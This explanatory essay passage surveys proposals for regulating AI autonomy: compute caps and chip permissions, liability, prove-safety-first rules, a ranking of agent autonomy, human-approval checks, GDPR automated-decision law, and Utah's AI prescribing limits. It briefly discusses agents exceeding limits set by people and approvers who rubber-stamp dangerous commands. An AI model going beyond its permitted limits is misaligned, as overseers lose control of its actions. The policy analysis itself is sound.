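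Autonomy is hard to measure, so Aguirre mainly proposes limiting computing. He suggested caps of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one. A computer working at the second limit would reach the first in about 116 days. Inspectors could check compliance because very few manufacturers make advanced chips. These manufacturers could design the chips to record their use securely and to need regular permission to keep running. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

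A cap on computing does not directly limit autonomy. A scaffold can turn a fairly small model into an agent, while an enormous predictor that only outputs probabilities might exceed the cap. Developers also keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would allow more capable systems every year. Strict liability targets autonomy more directly, but it applies only after somebody has suffered harm and can sue the developer.

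Max Tegmark, another physicist and co-founder of the institute, described tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Unlike Karnofsky's definition, this one allows a tool to act. Under Tegmark's proposal, developers would have to show that a system meets safety standards before releasing it, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe, and a regulator would not have to find the danger first. But nobody knows how to demonstrate control over a system much more intelligent than people, so the rule would in practice forbid building one, as Tegmark intends. He answered the objection that a rival country would build it anyway by arguing that each government has its own reasons to forbid a system it could not control.

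Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face would draw the line at a particular power. Their 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* ranks systems by how much of a program's course the model decides. The taxi example shows the differences:

| What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|
| nothing about what the program does next | it displays a suggested departure time |
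| which part of the program runs next | it sends a request to the taxi page or the train page |
| which tool to use, and with what input | it looks up the travel time for five o'clock |
| whether to take another step | it tries an earlier taxi after a refusal |
| what new code to write and run | it writes a program to search every taxi company's website |

They oppose building the last kind when it can go beyond limits that people have set, because they find that risks to people increase as users give up control. An inspector could check for this power by reading the code around the model, without determining whether the model has goals. But programming agents already routinely write and run code, usually within some limits, so the rule would depend on which limits count. The ranking also doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. An agent that can only use a bank's payment tool may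 do far more damage than one that runs its own code in a sealed-off environment.

Mitchell and her colleagues illustrate the value of human control with an incident from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and realised it was a false alarm. They rarely saw such an alarm and had independent evidence to check it against, whereas Anthropic's testers, who mostly approved the dangerous command, saw one routine request after another. A rule that requires human approval may therefore achieve little unless it also limits how much each person has to approve and gives them a way to check.

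### Laws about who makes the decision

Some laws already depend on whether a person or a machine decides. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has serious effects on them. A company could try to get around this by having a clerk approve every result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. The lender made the final choice, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

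Under this test, a system that only calculates and displays a result can count as the decision-maker because of how its readers behave. A court can look for evidence of this in the lender's records, such as how often staff go against the score. If staff followed the score in 97% of cases, that would not prove the system was making the decisions, but it would be a reason to ask whether anyone was really reviewing the results.

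American law makes a similar distinction for medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if it advises health professionals who can review the basis for the advice themselves and don't have to rely mainly on it. An app that analyses facial images and prescribes without a professional reading the case first does not seem to fit this exemption. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device, whether it needed federal review before the pilot began, and whether an AI may prescribe such treatments at all.

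Utah's agreements list what an AI may do. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the renewal agreement ruled out new prescriptions, changes of dose and controlled substances, and left companies liable if they harmed a patient. A list is much easier to enforce than a definition of autonomy, since an inspector can compare it with the prescriptions the system issued. It is also easy to change: new prescriptions were not allowed in January 2026, but by October the state had approved them for acne.
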